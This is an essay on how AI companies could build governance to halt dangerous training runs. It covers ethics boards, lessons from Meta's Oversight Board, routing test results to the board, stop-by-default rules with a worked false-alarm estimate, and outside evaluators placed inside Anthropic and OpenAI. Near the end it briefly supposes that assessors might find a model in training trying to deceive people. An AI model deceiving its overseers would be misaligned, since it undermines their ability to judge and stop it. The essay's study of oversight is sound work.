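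A board could advise directors, oversee releases, help assess risks and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues call the decision to release a model "a decisive moment" and suggest that a board might be able to veto or delay the release. A board with only that power would have nothing to decide on Friday, because nobody has proposed releasing the model. Authority over training would give it a decision to make, but would also bring it many more, most of them routine. The company's own teams might also assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on the board.

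Letting whistleblowers report to the ethics board could be especially useful for halts. In the paper's example, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could tell the board without sending secrets outside the company. But employees would have to know about this option and trust the board, and at least one member would need experience handling such reports. The authors find the idea promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

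An ethics board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity, which makes it external. Anthropic's trust is external in this sense, although it is part of the company's governance. An external board could serve several companies and hold them all to the same standard, which might ease the worry that a halt only helps rivals. But companies that compete this fiercely seem unlikely to give the same outsiders a veto.

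An external board's power often comes from a contract. A company that breaks the contract may only have to pay compensation, and one that expects to earn billions from a model might decide to pay. Rights that come from a charter or a special class of shares are usually easier to enforce.

Existing ethics boards have between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can include more kinds of expertise, but a smaller one is easier to convene at short notice. The time members give to the job probably matters more than the board's size. Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Somebody who spends an hour or two a week on the job may never learn what a normal test result looks like, which would make an alarming one hard to recognise.

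Voting rules can bias a board towards doing nothing if they require a very large majority or nearly full attendance. A board that can meet only at the company's request may not meet in an emergency.

A board needs resources, including money, information and outside expertise. Managers can withhold a bad result, delay it or bury it in a long document. Because managers can be too positive and whistleblowers too negative, a board needs several sources and has to check them against each other. Even when it has little time, it could call the tester as well as the tester's boss.

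### What Meta's Oversight Board can teach

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to obey an outside body on some questions. Its Oversight Board decides whether the company must restore or remove particular posts. For example, Meta took down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then reversed its decision when the Board overruled it. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports more than 200 decisions. The Board has also made over 300 non-binding recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part.

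An AI ethics board would face decisions more like a product launch than a single post, and the Oversight Board can only advise on launches. In November 2025 Meta asked the Board about expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. The Board replied on March 26, 2026, listing conditions under which Meta should delay a launch or exclude a country, but it didn't tell Meta to halt the expansion (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Suzanne Nossel, a Board member, acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the Board's powers are "sharply limited".

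Meta also has financial leverage over the Board. It doesn't pay the members directly, but it is the only contributor to the trust that funds them. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years. It later considered ending its support, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. In May 2026 it agreed to add $13 million to keep the Board going through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Even a board with binding powers may hesitate to annoy a company that is deciding whether to keep funding it.

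Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create independent bodies with funding that the companies can't take back. They also want to prevent a company from changing a body's standards when those standards become inconvenient. Otherwise the chief executive could raise the capability threshold and leave the ethics board with nothing to enforce.

An obvious objection to copying the Oversight Board is that a similar body would act too slowly to stop a training run. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post months later, although the delay does some harm to the person who wrote it. A training run that should have been stopped may finish before a panel publishes its reasons, and nobody can undo an attack that the model has already carried out. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, Julie Owono, one of the Board's founding members, calls oversight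 that only reviews individual cases after the harm "structurally too slow for AI".

The objection gets stronger as AI development speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, models would improve as much during a four-month review like the one on Community Notes as they previously did in about eight months.

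Owono proposes giving the body the authority and resources to issue guidance before risks grow. An AI ethics board could decide in advance what should stop a run, let on-call staff order the first stop, and review that decision within days. Its published decisions would then help in later cases. For example, if the board had already ruled that one failed cyberattack test was enough to stop a run, on-call staff wouldn't have to argue about it.

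Members of the Oversight Board tend to favor their own model. But AI companies could give written reasons and make decisions binding, as the Board does, without working at the Board's pace.

### Getting test results to people who can act

The easiest reform is probably to send test results to the ethics board and management at the same time. The company's testing software could do this automatically whenever a model crossed a threshold, so no employee would have to decide whether to bypass their manager.

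One drawback is that more people would know the company's secrets, and some might leak them. Raw results can also mislead people who aren't used to reading them. Testers may write less frankly, or avoid borderline tests, if they know each result goes to somebody who can stop the run.

A few full-time staff would make this information much more useful. One of them could read Friday's alert, talk to the testers and tell the members within an hour or two whether they needed to meet. The board should also have its own lawyer, because managers may well reply that it has no authority over training, and the members shouldn't have to rely on the company's lawyers to find out whether that is true. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel.

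OpenAI's nonprofit could easily afford this. Its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, and $30 million a year, the minimum Meta promised its Oversight Board in 2024, would be about 0.015% of that. Finding the people would be harder, because anyone who can judge these tests could probably earn more by building models. After a few years inside the company, they might also start to think like its managers, or leave for a rival and take what they know with them.

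### Stopping until the board agrees to restart

A company could also make stopping the default. If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, staff would stop the training run within an hour, and it could resume only after the ethics board voted to allow it. Management would then have a strong reason to reach board members quickly, even on a weekend. Under most current arrangements, the run continues if the members are unavailable.

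The most obvious drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company runs 200 tests a year that could trigger a stop, and the model has crossed the threshold in two of them. If the tests catch both but also wrongly flag 3% of the other 198, the company will have about eight stops a year, of which six are false alarms. If each stop lasts three days, the company will lose 18 days of training to false alarms, or about 5% of the year.

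Judging by these invented numbers, a company could probably tolerate this rule if its tests were fairly accurate. OpenAI's September pause alone lasted 11 days. A company using the rule could normally resume from a saved copy of the model, so it wouldn't lose completed work. If the board's staff could clear half the false alarms within a few hours, the time lost would fall to about nine days. But a test that wrongly flagged 20% of safe results would raise about 40 false alarms a year, and the company would soon want to abandon the rule.

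Frequent false alarms could also make the board careless. After six of them, members might lift the next stop without properly reading the results. Managers would have an incentive to choose easier tests or raise the threshold, so the rule would work much better if the board had to approve such changes. But needing approval would make it harder to correct a bad test quickly, which matters because tests in this field go out of date within months.

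### Protecting members and publishing what they do

Members are more likely to order an unpopular halt if they can't lose their seats for it. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Schuett and colleagues add that a company should never be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. On a committee of five with staggered three-year terms, no more than two terms would normally end in any one year, so whoever appoints the members would need more than a year to replace a majority.

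The same protection would keep a bad member in place. Someone who never reads the test results, or who votes to stop everything, could stay for three years. Expertise in AI also goes out of date quickly. A good definition of "cause" would include missing meetings and leaking secrets, but exclude voting against a launch.

Publishing every halt would let outsiders see whether the board uses its power. A short notice could give the date, what stopped, how the members voted, their reasons and who ended the halt. If the company also published decisions to continue, members might be more careful, because they would have to explain their decision either way.

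But publishing news of a halt too early could reveal a security flaw before engineers had fixed it. At a listed company, the news might also lower the share price, which would give board members another reason to hesitate before ordering a halt. They might make informal requests instead, which would never appear in the record. Waiting a month or two to publish would give the engineers time, but employees would then know something important that investors didn't.

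Companies and outsiders will also disagree about how much detail to publish. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a decent reason to hide research methods, but a much weaker one to hide the date of a halt or how the board's members voted.

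### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and then Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. By October 15, six people from METR had Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

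Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

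Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison isn't perfect. It is quite a poor comparison for halts, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop doing something dangerous, while METR can publish a worrying report but can't stop a training run.

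OpenAI's version, announced on November 16, is more limited. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks, according to thezvi. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

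If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule would probably discourage a tester who wanted to warn somebody on Friday night. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's original promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise".

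Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors might discover that a model in training was trying to deceive people, which would be very useful to know. But if management kept training a model after it had crossed a threshold, it wouldn't clearly be anyone's job to ask why.

The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have company employees watch the evaluators work and to bar evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Employees would probably be less willing to talk to evaluators while colleagues watched. Anthropic relies on binding agreements and keeps METR's team separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This seems better, although it prevents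 those colleagues from spotting the team's mistakes.

Another risk is that people may be falsely reassured, assuming that someone inside the company would prevent a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and The Indian Express reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

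Evaluators could do much more to help bring about a halt if they could take urgent findings straight to people with the power to stop a run. At OpenAI, that could mean calling the SSC's chair on Friday night. At Anthropic, it could mean calling the trustees and the board's safety and risk committee together. The added risk of leaks would be fairly small, because the evaluators already have the information and the directors and trustees owe fiduciary duties. A bigger drawback might be that employees would speak less openly to evaluators if a casual conversation could stop their project. Limiting these calls to crossed thresholds and serious incidents would reduce that problem and still cover the Friday test.
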